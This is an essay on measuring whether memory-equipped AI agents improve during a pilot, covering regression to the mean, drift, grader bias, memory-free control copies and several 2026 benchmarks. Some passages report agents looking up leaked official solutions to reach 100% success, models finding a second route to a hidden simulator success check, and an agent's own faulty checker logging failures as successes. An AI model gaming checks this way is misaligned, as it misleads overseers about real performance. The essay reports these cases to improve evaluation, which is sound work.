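Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this division of labour in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*. One model attempted tasks, and another read the records of those attempts and revised the first model's skills and, in one benchmark, its instructions and memory too. They changed one model at a time to measure how well each model wrote updates and how much each gained from using them. They tested seven models as writers and six as users on three benchmarks covering software repair, the use of online tools and a mixture of practical jobs.

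The choice of writer made little difference. Averaged over three users, the gains from the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, was the best writer on the practical jobs.

Gains varied much more between the models using the memory. On software repair, Qwen3-235B rose from 20.7% to 40.0%, while the weaker Qwen3-32B rose from 3.6% to 8.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 74.2% to 76.8%. Models of middling ability also gained the most with online tools. But on the practical jobs, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most, and it started at only 5.8%. Memory may help models of middling ability most, but these results don't support a fixed range of starting scores, such as 30–80%.

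The weakest model, Qwen3-32B, often failed to use the skills it had. On the practical jobs, it opened at least one skill in 25% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Opus. When it opened one, it followed the guidance 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus.

The choice of writer made little difference in Lin and colleagues' experiment, where every writer worked from the user's own attempts. In the robot study, *SEAR*, changing the library moved GPT-5.6-sol's score by up to 18 points, but Opus and Kimi-k3 had done the earlier tasks themselves, so their libraries differed in experience as well as writing. Both results could hold if an agent's attempts matter more than who writes them up.

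Wang and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues' study as showing that much apparent self-improvement is "lucky resampling", but the study did not test that. Lin and colleagues graded each task before using its record to update the skills, so an agent could not benefit from retrying the same task. However, they did not compare their agents with one that made repeated attempts without updates. They also measured a user's gain as the largest of its gains with three different writers. On 500 software tasks, chance alone could make the best of three scores exceed the typical one by as much as 1.6 points on average. That is small compared with Qwen3-235B's gain of 19.3 points, but it could be a large part of Opus's 2.6.

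### Failed tasks improve on their own

Regression to the mean can make new notes seem to work on tasks that an agent failed before, even if the operator picks only tasks that it failed twice. Suppose an agent tries 80 tasks twice each, of which 40 are impossible for it and 40 are tasks it completes half the time. All the impossible tasks fail both times, and so do about ten of the others, so 50 tasks look unsolvable. On a third try, the agent will complete about five of these, or 10%, even with no new experience. An operator who adds notes before the third try might wrongly credit them with all five.

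Wang and colleagues checked how much of their library's apparent benefit arose in this way. They had run each model on each task three times without a library, and usually three times with one. They selected the 276 combinations of model and task in which the first two runs without a library had failed in all ten test scenes. In these cases, a run with the library succeeded in at least one scene 32.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for the third run without a library. The library can account for only the 10-point difference, and with 276 cases the margin of error is roughly seven points either way.

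The check works because it selects the tasks with one set of runs and measures success with another. The third run without a library played no part in the selection, so it could succeed by luck just as easily as the run with the library. A less careful analysis of the same data would give a much more impressive figure. All three runs without a library failed completely on 214 combinations, and at least one run with the library succeeded on 96 of these, or 45%. But this analysis uses every run without a library to choose the tasks, which leaves none for comparison, and it counts a success in any of up to three runs with the library.

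Regression can also lower scores. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a customer-service agent that writes new rules for itself after failures. Before keeping new rules, the system tested them on some tasks that had gone wrong and some that the agent had always completed. When the researchers reran the agent with its old rules, its success rate rose from 46.4% to 50.8% on the first group and fell from 100% to 92.9% on the second. New rules with no effect would therefore have seemed to fix some tasks and break others.

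The system avoided this by running the old and new rules afresh, six times each, on every task. If it had compared the new rules with the original results, it would have made the opposite decision about 22 of the 60 sets of rules. When the shop tests a note on the questions that prompted it, it should likewise ask those questions again both with and without the note, and leave the original failures out of the comparison.

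The size of the effect depends on how often an agent's results change by chance. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) had three models repeat simple tool calls with the randomness setting at zero, and results changed on at most 2.7% of the tasks. Luan and colleagues used the same setting for their long web tasks, but when they reran 54 successful attempts three times each, 39 of them failed at least once. The shop can measure this for its own agent by emptying the agent's memory, asking it the same 30 questions three times and counting how many answers change between right and wrong.

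## Did the model, the environment or the grading change during the pilot?

Comparing an agent's early and late scores assumes that only its memory changed in between, which is rarely true over a pilot of several weeks. The model's host may change how it runs, engineers may edit the harness, the website may get a new layout, and graders may grow tired or hand the job to someone else. Such changes are called drift.

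Drift can affect either E₂ − E₁ or B in the formula D = E₂ − E₁ + B. A better model or a more lenient grader raises B, the change in score that an agent with no memory would have shown, and this looks like learning. Other changes lower E₂ by making the agent's notes wrong. For example, if the shop moves its order history to a new page, an agent without notes searches for the page as it always did, while the agent with notes goes to the old address.

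### The model behind the name

Most companies rent a model that runs on its provider's computers, and the provider can withdraw it. In the robot study, *SEAR*, the provider retired DeepSeek-v4-flash while Wang and colleagues were still testing it. The runs with a library had covered only 58 of the 105 RoboLab tasks. On those 58, the agent scored 30.7% with its library and 26.6% without one, a gain of 4.1 points. Its score without a library on all 105 tasks was 23.1%. Comparing the 30.7% with that score would have given a gain of 7.6 points, nearly half of it because the 58 tasks were easier than the full set. For the tasks with hardware faults, the team used the successor model on both sides of the comparison.

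If a model becomes unavailable halfway through a pilot, the shop can continue with another one, but it should treat the two periods as separate pilots. The Bob agent's scores varied so much between models that the difference could easily hide the effect of any notes.

Providers often offer a model under a general name, which they may redirect to newer versions, and under a dated name for one specific version. Using the dated name, called version pinning, prevents silent upgrades, but the hardware and software that run the model can still change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made Claude's responses worse in August and September 2025, while the model names stayed the same. One bug sent ordinary requests to servers meant for very long ones. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Later requests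 from the same user tended to go to the same wrong server, so one company could have fared much worse than the average. If a pilot ran from late August to late September, the agent's results might have improved only because Anthropic fixed the bugs.

Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Providers announce some problems while they are still happening. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI announced on its status page that it was investigating a potential issue with three of its API services (*6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*, 2026). The notice didn't include the issue's cause or size, but the shop should still record the date of any such notice about the model it uses.

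### Edits to the harness

An agent can also get better or worse when only its harness changes. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about Claude Code, its harness for programming work, to three edits. None of them affected the models that other companies used through the API.

| Change to the product | In effect | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
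| Lower default for how much the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Users found it less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful, repetitive behaviour |
| Instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls | 16 to 20 April | 3% drop on one test |

A pilot that ran from 27 March to 24 April would have started with the first two problems and finished with none. The agent would probably have seemed less forgetful by the end, just as one might expect from an agent building up a memory. The third edit had passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of tests.

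The shop controls its own harness and can leave it unchanged until the pilot ends. If the shop has to make an urgent repair, it should record the exact time and analyse the periods before and after separately.

*Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) describes a deliberate change to DunCrew, an agent already in daily use for programming, web searches and documents. Deng added a program called Governor, which labels each step as exploring, executing, planning or verifying, and puts a warning in the prompt when the pattern looks unproductive, for example after 12 exploring steps in a row. DunCrew succeeded on 88.1% of 101 tasks in the four days before the change and 94.3% of 246 tasks afterwards. It also used 44% fewer tokens per task after the change.

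Deng lists three confounds: the tasks may have changed, the user may have adapted to the agent, and other parts of the system may have improved. DunCrew also has a persistent memory, so someone could attribute the same six points to the agent learning from experience. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were 12 failures before the change and 14 after, and Fisher's test gives p = 0.07.

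Deng controlled one source of drift by freezing the system prompt before data collection began. The project's Git history, a record of every edit to its files, shows that the prompt last changed three days earlier. But the model was a preview version of Qwen hosted by Alibaba, and Alibaba could still have changed it during the pilot.

In the later period, the agent succeeded on 96.4% of the tasks in which Governor intervened and 86.8% of the others. The difference may not be due to the warnings, because a task has to last a while before a rule can apply. Deng notes that most of the other tasks were short and that their failures came in the first few steps, before Governor could intervene. Deng recommends a randomised test in which tasks with and without Governor run during the same period.

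### Websites, tools and worn parts

The customer-management tasks in the SCUBA benchmark run on a live product, and updates to the website made some of them invalid. Ye and colleagues removed these by hand before their experiments. If tasks become invalid during a pilot, the shop has to remove them from both the early and the late results. Suppose its agent gets 15 of 30 test questions right on day 1. By day 14, a redesign has made six of the questions impossible, and the agent gets 14 of the remaining 24 right, so its success rate seems to have risen from 50% to 58%. But if it got 13 of those same 24 right on day 1, its early score on them was 54%, and about half of the apparent gain came from dropping the six questions.

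Repairs to an environment can look like sudden learning. In *SEAR*, the simulator's description of the robot placed the gripper's offset along the wrong axis. The agent discovered the error in two of three otherwise identical runs, and its programs scored 26.7% and 34.1%. In the third run it never found the error, and its program scored 0.5%. Wang and colleagues corrected the description and repeated the third run from the beginning, and the new program scored 25.0%. If they had made the correction midway through the run, the score might have jumped by more than 20 points because of their repair.

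Wear on physical equipment can instead hide improvement. On the real robot, practice wore through the gripper's pads. A robot may show no improvement if its pads get worse while it learns to grasp better.

### What earlier tasks leave behind

An agent changes its environment as it works. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes a system for training agents on Android phones. Fully resetting a phone takes several minutes, so the system only returns to the home screen between tasks, which can leave files and clipboard contents behind. Resetting the phone also can't undo effects outside it, such as social media posts. The developers still fully reset the phones from time to time, because accumulated changes could otherwise make a fixed set of tasks trivial. For example, an agent asked to save a contact has nothing to do if the contact is still there from an earlier attempt.

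The shop can measure this effect by running a memory-free copy of its agent twice, once on the website as the original agent left it and once on a freshly restored test version of the site. Since the copy has no notes in either run, any difference beyond chance comes from what the original agent left on the site.

In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks, with the same graders, either in a fresh session for each task or in one continuous session. The continuous sessions had up to 20 personal-assistant tasks on a simulated phone or up to 40 software repairs. The conversation and the agent's own files carried over between tasks in both kinds of continuous session. The state of the phone's apps also carried over, but each software repair began from the correct starting version of the code.

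Continuous sessions did not make the agents more successful. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 averaged within two points of their fresh-session scores, and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. But all three models wrote 20–60% fewer tokens, and on the phone tasks the reduction began with the second task. They inspected fewer files and reused scripts they had written earlier. A company that measured only speed would therefore have seen rapid improvement.

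Some of the reused scripts contained hidden assumptions. One fetched a phone's contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, so it silently missed the rest when a later task needed a longer list. Attempts that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for attempts that used scripts that checked whether they had fetched everything. Froger and colleagues did not assign the scripts at random, so the difference may partly reflect the tasks in which agents wrote them.

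In a pilot that the team excluded from its results, a setup mistake gave the agents access to the software project's later history, which contained the official solutions. In continuous sessions, the agents discovered during the first tasks that they could look up these solutions, and success reached 100% by the third task. This rise never occurred in fresh sessions, because each reset erased the discovery. Comparing the agent with a memory-free copy would not have exposed the problem, because the copy would have scored much lower and the difference would have counted as an effect of experience. Someone had to notice that the success was implausible and find out how the agents had achieved it.

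### Users who learn to ask

People who use an agent every day learn which requests work. The shop's staff may start to include the order number, or stop asking questions that the agent always gets wrong. In Anthropic's *Economic Index*, experienced users' conversations succeeded more often, even after adjusting for the task and the model. Some of that gap may come from better requests. In a pilot of an agent with a memory, gains from better requests would look like the agent's own progress.

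Users can also make an agent's work harder. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports OpenAI's investigation into complaints that its programming agent, Codex, had got worse. The team found no single large cause, but it did find that users were connecting more external tools over time and that more sessions were long enough for the harness to replace the conversation with a summary. Performance fell in tests as the number of summaries in a session grew.

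The shop can check whether the requests improved by giving a memory-free copy of the agent early and late questions of the same kind, in their original wording, on the same day. If the copy does better on the late ones, a person can rewrite both sets in a standard form and repeat the test. If the gap disappears, it came from the wording, and if it remains, the late questions were probably easier.

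### An agent that judged its own work

In one part of *SEAR*, agents practised without instructions or an outside judge, so they had to judge whether their own attempts had worked. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote a program to check whether the robot had put an object in the right place. It adjusted the program using 16 attempts, three of which had failed. The object had not moved in any of those three, so the agent had no example of an object moved to the wrong place.

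The checking program declared success in 699 later attempts and was wrong in 91% of them. The agent used the program's verdict to decide when to stop, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. The agent also saved the verdict in memory as a fact, which carried over to every later session. On the final test, which a separate judge graded, this run scored 4.6%, while two runs with the same setup but without the faulty checker scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Scores varied a good deal between runs anyway, so the checker may not explain the whole gap.

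The agent had recorded all 699 attempts as successes. The shop's agent could make the same mistake if it counted a question as solved whenever the customer didn't write back. Some of those customers would have given up without getting an answer.

Instead of relying on such records, Wang and colleagues passed each finished program to a judge that ran separately, used test scenes the agent had never seen and ignored any success the program reported. They recommend never letting an agent's own checker decide when practice ends unless an independent check confirms the result. They also advise recording where each memory came from so that someone can retest it later.

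Even this separation needs testing. In an abandoned pilot, the team tried to hide the simulator's success check from the agents. The patch blocked only one route to it, and two models found another within one session.

### Regrading early and late work together

A grader outside the agent can still change during a pilot. Let s be the share of answers that are really correct, a the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured success rate is

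s × a + (1 − s) × f

Suppose 60% of the agent's answers are correct throughout the pilot, and the grader always accepts 95% of correct answers. In the first week, the grader checks carefully and accepts 10% of wrong answers, so the measured accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 10% = 61%. By the last week, the grader trusts the agent and accepts 40% of wrong answers, so the measured accuracy is 73%, an apparent improvement of 12 percentage points.

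If a and f stay fixed, a grader's mistakes can't create a rise of this kind. They multiply any real change by a − f, which is 0.85 for the careful grader, so a true gain of 20 points would appear as 17. A consistent grader with some faults is therefore better for measuring change than a good one that changes. Replacing a faulty grader halfway through can do more harm than keeping it, because scores can jump even though the work hasn't changed, as some of Bob's did when it corrected its scoring program.

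The shop can remove most grader drift by regrading every answer at the end of the pilot. For each question, it should save the request, the answer and the evidence needed to judge it, such as a copy of the customer's account page from that day, because an order count that was correct in March may be wrong by April. Before the regrading, someone removes dates, version numbers and any notes the harness retrieved, since a transcript full of notes would show the grader that it came from late in the pilot. A program then shuffles the early and late answers together, and one grader judges them all by the same written criteria.

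If the grader is a language model, the shop should grade the whole batch with one pinned version within a day or so. If the provider has retired the version used during the pilot, the shop should regrade all the answers with the new one instead of combining old and new grades.

People should check the grader's grades, because a fixed grader can still become less accurate as the agent changes. An agent that learns to write longer and more confident answers may get more wrong ones past the same grader, which raises f and therefore the measured rate. Two people can judge a random sample of answers from each period, without seeing the grader's grades or each other's, and then settle their disagreements. The shop can then estimate a and f separately for the early and late answers.

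A small sample gives only a rough estimate of f. If 40% of answers are wrong, a sample of 40 from each period will include about 16 wrong ones. An unchanged grader might accept two of these in the early period and five in the later one. In a pilot with 40 questions, having people grade every answer is simpler. At three minutes per answer, this takes each person two hours.

For a longer pilot that needs grades every week, the shop can mix the same 20 old answers into each batch. If the graders accept 11 of them in the first week and 16 in the last, they have probably become more lenient. The graders should not know which answers these are, and human graders should have enough other work between batches to forget them.

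### Changes that make notes out of date

*Experience Rot* showed that outdated examples can make an agent fail at tasks it could do before. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how agents cope when the facts they rely on change without notice while they work. Their benchmark, ReScopeBench, has 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, such as railway ticketing and medical appointments. In each application, an agent works through 16 to 32 tasks that depend on the same facts, such as where records are kept and which rules apply to them. Some of these facts change at 26 points across the benchmark. For example, a directory may move while the delivery policy inside it stays the same, so the agent has to correct the location in its notes but keep the policy.

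The team ran 20 models through every application twice, once with their notes, skills and history kept between tasks and once with these cleared before each task. The models averaged 18 out of 100 without experience and 60 with it. On the first task after a change, they averaged only 36 with experience.

The runs without experience serve as a control in case the tasks after a change were harder in themselves. When the location or structure of records changed, the advantage of having experience fell by 36 points from the task just before the change to the first one after it, then recovered almost completely by the fourth affected task. When the tools changed, the advantage fell by 37 points and was still nine points below its earlier level at the fourth affected task.

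The notes recovered more slowly than these scores suggest. Huang and colleagues examined 487 cases in which an agent had recorded the relevant facts correctly before a change. The notes contained 21% of the new information after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. The agents kept about 90% of the facts that were still true, so they were much better at preserving accurate notes than at correcting outdated ones.

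The 42-point benefit of experience is probably larger than most companies would see. The benchmark's tasks share facts by design, and limits on certain actions prevent an agent from rediscovering everything each time. On the ordinary tasks that Froger and colleagues used, carrying over experience brought no clear gain in success. Each model also went through each application only once per condition, so small differences between models mean little.

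The timing of a change can distort a pilot's results. If the shop redesigns its website two days before the final test, a useful memory may look worthless. If the pilot starts measuring just after a redesign, the agent's return to its earlier performance will look like new learning. The shop should report the date of any such change beside the curve and continue the pilot long enough to see whether the agent's notes become useful again.

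### Sentinel tasks and a change log

Sentinel tasks are a fixed set of tasks that a memory-free copy of the agent attempts at regular intervals. The copy can't learn, so a lasting change in its score must come from the model, the harness, the environment or the grading. The tasks should have known answers that a simple program can check, which rules out grading as the cause. The copy should use the same model version, account and harness as the agent, and its transcripts must stay out of the agent's memory.

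The shop should choose tasks that the copy completes about half the time, because scores on very easy or very hard tasks barely change. It can run these tasks on both the live website and a saved test version of it. If the score falls only on the live site, the site has changed. If it falls on both, the model or the harness is more likely to be the cause.

To tell those two apart, the shop can run an old version of its harness alongside the new one on the same day. In its investigation, the Codex team similarly reran a set of tests on every version of its command-line program from 0.40 onwards. Tibo reports that version 0.45 performed equally well on a number of tests with about 10% fewer tokens. The shop usually can't rerun an old version of a hosted model, since last month's servers no longer exist, so it has to start its sentinel tasks before anything goes wrong.

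Twenty sentinel tasks, each attempted once a day on five days a week, give 100 results a week, which is too few to detect small changes reliably. Because the tasks stay the same, the only noise comes from the model's randomness, and the difference between two weekly scores has a standard deviation of up to seven percentage points. Comparing two weeks will therefore detect a 20-point change about 80% of the time but will usually miss a five-point change. Detecting a three-point change would take about 4,400 attempts before the change and another 4,400 after it.

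A change log makes the scores easier to interpret. It should record the date and time of every change to the model version, harness, website, tools, grading criteria and graders, along with notices from the provider. The table shows how the shop might use one in an invented pilot with 100 sentinel attempts a week.

| Week | Entry in the log | Agent, customers' questions | Memory-free copy, sentinel tasks |
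|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 45% | 50% |
| 2 | None | 47% | 49% |
| 3 | Provider raises the default amount of reasoning | 58% | 61% |
| 4 | None | 59% | 60% |

The agent's success rate rises by 14 points: two before the provider changed the model's settings, 11 in the week of the change, and one afterwards. The copy's average also rises by 11 points between the first two weeks and the last two, which is more than chance would usually produce. Extra reasoning may affect results on the sentinel tasks and on customers' questions differently, so subtracting 11 from 14 may not show how much of the agent's gain came from learning.

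Testing a memory-free copy of the agent can't reveal outdated notes, because the copy has no notes. The shop can detect them by also giving the sentinel tasks to the agent itself, with its memory frozen during the test. If the copy's score holds steady while the agent's falls, the agent's notes are the likely cause, and the log may show which change to the website made them wrong.

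## How does a memory-free copy isolate the effect of experience?

A memory-free copy can attempt every task the agent attempts, not only the sentinel tasks. If both work under the same conditions, the difference between their scores directly estimates the effect of experience.

The method needs tasks that can be run twice, such as benchmark tasks or saved questions on a test copy of the shop's website. The agent starts with an empty memory and works through the tasks in order. The copy gets the same tasks in the same order, but the harness empties its memory before each one. Both have the same model version, tools, instructions, grader and limits. Each uses a separate test website, so neither encounters changes the other made. The evaluator runs them side by side, one task at a time, so that any change the model's provider makes affects both at about the same point. The evaluator then subtracts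 the copy's result from the agent's on each task.

### A ten-task example

Suppose the shop has ten saved questions, ordered from easiest to hardest. In the table, 1 is a right answer and 0 is a wrong one.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Memory-free copy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
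| Difference | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The agent's success rate falls from 80% on the first five questions to 60% on the last five, while the memory-free copy's falls from 80% to 20%. The agent's lead grows from zero to 40 percentage points, as we would expect if its notes were becoming more useful, even though its success rate alone suggests it is getting worse. In the formula D = E₂ − E₁ + B, the agent's change of −20 points (D) combines a 40-point gain from experience (E₂ − E₁) with a 60-point loss from harder questions (B).

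Ten questions are too few to show that the notes helped. The agent and the copy differ on only four of them, three in the agent's favour, and the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.63. Comparing the agent with the copy removes the bias caused by changing question difficulty, but it doesn't remove random variation in the results.

### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues built Continual Learning Bench, published in June 2026, around this comparison. Each task stream had to meet three criteria. A new system must start well below the maximum score because it has to learn things that are specific to that stream and that a model doesn't know from training. The problems must share a hidden structure, such as the conventions of a database or the habits of a poker opponent. Earlier problems must also produce observations or feedback that an agent can use to work out that structure. Two or three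 experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

One of the six streams has an agent answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon products and reviews. The column names are abbreviated, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A wrong answer scores 0, and a right one scores

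1 − (queries used)/15

For a question about verified purchases of electronics, an agent that has noted the right table and column needs one query and scores 0.93. A memory-free copy has to find them again and might need three queries and score 0.80, so the gain on that question is 0.13.

After question 20, the researchers change the database. Electronics gets a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays. An agent that follows its notes can still query the old column and get an outdated price with no error message.

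To combine streams with different scoring scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the headroom, which is the room for improvement above the copy's score:

ĝ = (r_agent − r_copy)/(r_max − r_copy)

Here r_agent and r_copy are average scores over the stream, and r_max is the highest achievable average. In the ten-question example, ĝ is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 40%.

The simplest system, which keeps the full history of earlier problems in the prompt of Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the highest average gain over the six streams, at 25.4%. ACE, which maintains a written playbook and used GPT-5.4, gained 8.6% and cost the most to run. Because these two systems differ in model as well as memory, comparisons that use the same model are fairer. With GPT-5.4, the full history gained 20.1%, ACE 8.6%, a notepad 7.8%, and Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves the most relevant ones, 20.2%. With Sonnet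 4.6, the programming harness Claude Code gained 23.9%, well within the margin of error of the full history's 25.4%. The results show that elaborate memory is often no better than a plain record, but they don't establish that the plain record is always best.

In late November 2026, the benchmark's public leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems, but its averages differ somewhat from those in the paper. On the leaderboard, Asawa and colleagues report gains of 24.1% for both Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6 with the full history, 7.7% for ACE, and 15.6% for GPT-5.4 with a notepad, which is twice the paper's figure.

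### What an average gain hides

Asawa and colleagues publish each system's total score and gain on every stream, so anyone can calculate ĝ for each system. The table shows ĝ for two systems that use Sonnet 4.6.

| Stream | Full history | Notepad |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | 71% | 75% |
| Questions about a database | 25% | 11% |
| Mapping radio transmitters | 24% | 23% |
| Repairing software | 23% | 8% |
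| Estimating patients' survival | 7% | 16% |
| Playing poker | 3% | −25% |
| Average | 25.4% | 18.2% |

Sales forecasting accounts for almost half of the full history's average. The notepad did slightly better than the full history at forecasting, but at poker it cut the agent's winnings by almost two thirds compared with playing each hand with no memory of earlier ones. An average gain of 18% doesn't describe either result, so a company considering this memory would need to know whether its own work is more like forecasting or poker.

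Averaging the gain over time, like averaging it over streams, can hide differences, so Asawa and colleagues split the gain into two parts at each change of conditions, such as a new poker opponent or the revised database. The first problem after a change tests stability (whether older knowledge still helps), and the problems that follow test plasticity (whether the agent learns from new feedback). ACE and the full history with GPT-5.4 showed almost no stability, so nearly all their gain came from repeated work under the same conditions.

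The stability figure is based on very little data in some streams. The shop's database changes only once, so only one question in each run measures how well knowledge carries over. The first question of the stream also counts as a boundary, but the agent has no experience yet. For a more reliable measure, the shop could compare the agent with its memory-free copy on the first five questions after the change and average the results over several runs.

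### Noise in both scores

The gain is a difference between two measured scores, so it contains the noise from both. If the agent's score has a standard deviation of σ from run to run and the copy's has τ, then with R runs of the agent and Q of the copy, the standard error of the gain is

√(σ²/R + τ²/Q)

Asawa and colleagues ran each agent five times but each copy only once, because the order of problems cannot affect a copy without memory. The model's randomness still affects the copy's score, however. The margins of error they give for the gains on each stream are the same as those for the agent's scores, so they leave out the copy's noise. If the copy's scores varied as much as the agent's from run to run (σ = τ), the true margins would be about 2.4 times as wide. Three runs of each would then give a standard error about a quarter smaller than five of the agent and one of the copy. The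 copy may well vary less than the agent, since it has no notes through which an early mistake could spread, but one run is not enough to find out.

The published scores suggest that this noise matters. Five of the systems use GPT-5.4, so with empty memories they should perform similarly, apart from differences in their prompts and tools. But on the survival estimates, their copies scored from 0.38 to 1.38, out of a possible 3.24. The notepad's copy scored highest, so the notepad had the worst gain, −48%. If its copy had scored 0.99, as the full-history system's copy did, the gain would have been −23%, and the notepad's average over all six streams would have been 12.0% instead of 7.8%.

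Dividing by the headroom magnifies noise when the copy already does well. Suppose the shop's copy answers 90% of questions correctly and the agent 92%, so that ĝ is 20%. If the copy happened to score two points higher, ĝ would be zero, and if it scored two points lower, ĝ would be 33%. If the copy scored 50% and the agent 60%, ĝ would also be 20%, but the same two-point errors in the copy's score would move it only to 17% or 23%. The measure also treats gains and losses unequally, because ĝ can never exceed 100% but falls to −100% if the copy scores 90% and the agent 80%.

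The benchmark's first criterion is meant to keep the headroom large. The software repair tasks meet it least well, because they come from a public benchmark that models may have seen in training, and the GPT-5.4 copies already scored between 8 and 10 out of 19. If a company's agent already succeeds on most tasks, the company should report the difference in points along with both scores, and either omit ĝ or treat it as a rough guide.

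### A copy that is worse than it should be

A gain can be large because the agent performs well or because its memory-free copy performs badly. On the survival estimates, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain of the 12 systems but also the lowest score. Its copy scored even lower, at −1.58, while the copy of the full-history system with the same model scored 0.58.

Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026) found a clearer case in *PAST-Bench*, which tested changes to Hermes, a harness for personal assistants. One change was a gate that blocks any answer that depends on earlier sessions until the agent has consulted its memory. The table gives average scores with the model MiniMax-M2.7, on a scale from 0 to 1.

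| Harness | With retained experience | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Hermes with the gate | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The gate increased the benefit of experience but made the agent worse in both conditions. An agent whose harness is built around memory may waste effort when that memory is empty, or follow instructions that no longer make sense. The difference between the two conditions still correctly measures how much this agent depends on its experience, but it can't show whether a company would be better off with another agent.

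To answer that question, the shop can add a third condition that runs the same model on the same questions in a simple harness with no memory features. If the agent scores 60%, its memory-free copy 40% and the simple agent 58%, experience adds 20 points, but 18 of those points only make up for what the agent's own harness loses.

### What the copy must and must not share

Emptying the notes does not always remove the agent's experience. In the sales-forecasting stream, files in the workspace carry over from one forecast to the next, so the agent can save code and even trained forecasting models. If an evaluator cleared only the conversation and the notes, the copy would still have those files, and the measured gain would be too small. The software-repair stream avoids this by starting every repair in a fresh container with the original version of the code.

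The evaluator should list every place where the agent can leave something: notes, transcripts, scripts, browser logins, shared documents and the project itself. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a study of an agent that plays puzzle games, simplifies this by keeping everything the agent knows in one directory. An evaluator could reset such an agent by restoring the directory, including the harness's log of every interaction, to its original state.

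With a shared project such as a code base, it may be better not to reset everything. If the agent spent a week tidying the code, later repairs may be easier for anyone. As with the shop's website, the evaluator can separate the benefit of the tidying from the benefit of the notes by running one memory-free copy on the tidied code and another on the original.

Even with equal limits, the agent will usually use more tokens than its copy because it has notes to read. To check whether extra computation alone would do as well, the shop could let the copy use as many tokens as the agent by reasoning longer or checking its answer. The agent's total should include the tokens it uses to write and reorganise notes between tasks, which can easily be left out when limits are set per task.

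### Turning retained experience on and off

*PAST-Bench* applies the comparison to personal assistants. It has 204 short sessions in 26 groups. In the early sessions of a typical group, a user gives the agent a preference, a procedure or a correction. The harness then clears the conversation, and later sessions test whether the agent applies what it was told without the user repeating it. Xue and colleagues run these later sessions twice with the same prompt, tools and grader, once with access to everything the agent saved and once without.

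With Hermes, all seven models scored 0.13 to 0.24 points higher with retained experience, on a scale from 0 to 1. With MiniMax-M2.7 in other harnesses, the difference ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. Agent-Zero, the harness with the negative result, lost 0.27 points on the sessions that tested memory for simple facts.

In six of the benchmark's groups, the researchers put the necessary information into the agent's memory before the first session. These groups test whether the agent looks in the right place at the right time, which any agent with a memory needs to do, rather than whether it learns from its own experience.

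Xue and colleagues also check the logs for evidence that the agent saved, retrieved and used the relevant item. Hermes and another harness, nanobot, both gained 0.13 points, but Hermes scored 0.64 on this evidence and nanobot 0.57. Most of nanobot's gain came from tasks with corrected information, and its logs did not consistently show an item being written and later read. Such evidence can't prove that the item caused the success, but a lack of it is a good reason to look for another explanation.

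Run-to-run variation limits what the benchmark can show about small differences. Xue and colleagues added five changes to Hermes, including the gate, and the average gain rose from 0.13 to 0.15, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.06 over three runs, so they don't claim a stable overall improvement.

### Returning tasks with new details

If every problem in a stream appears only once, an evaluator can't tell how well the agent would handle the same kind of problem again. StreamBench, a benchmark from 2024, gave agents a single shuffled pass through its problems, with feedback only on whether each answer was right. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) instead brings the same tasks back with new details.

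The tasks are puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid into another. A program generates fresh grids for each rule, so an agent can reuse the rule but not an old answer. The stream has 25 rules and 200 puzzles. Each rule appears a few times, is absent for about 30 puzzles and then returns, until the agent has seen it eight times. On each puzzle, the agent may request up to eight worked examples and make up to eight wrong attempts. Each example or wrong attempt adds one point to its penalty, and an agent that never finds the answer receives the full 16 points.

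Measuring how much of its budget an agent uses, instead of how many puzzles it solves, lets the benchmark detect learning in an agent that already solves nearly every puzzle. One such agent ran GLM-5.3 Flash in a harness called prime-agent. Once it had met every rule, it still used 13.6% of the budget on each puzzle it solved, whereas an agent with perfect memory would have used none. Its memory-free copy, which Lenton and colleagues call the "reset", used 17.5%.

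Dividing by all of the copy's spending would be unfair on this stream, because no memory of a rule can help the first time the rule appears. Let U be the agent's average spending, U₀ the copy's, and U\* that of an agent that pays the copy's price the first time it meets each rule and nothing afterwards. The share learned is

L = (U₀ − U)/(U₀ − U\*)

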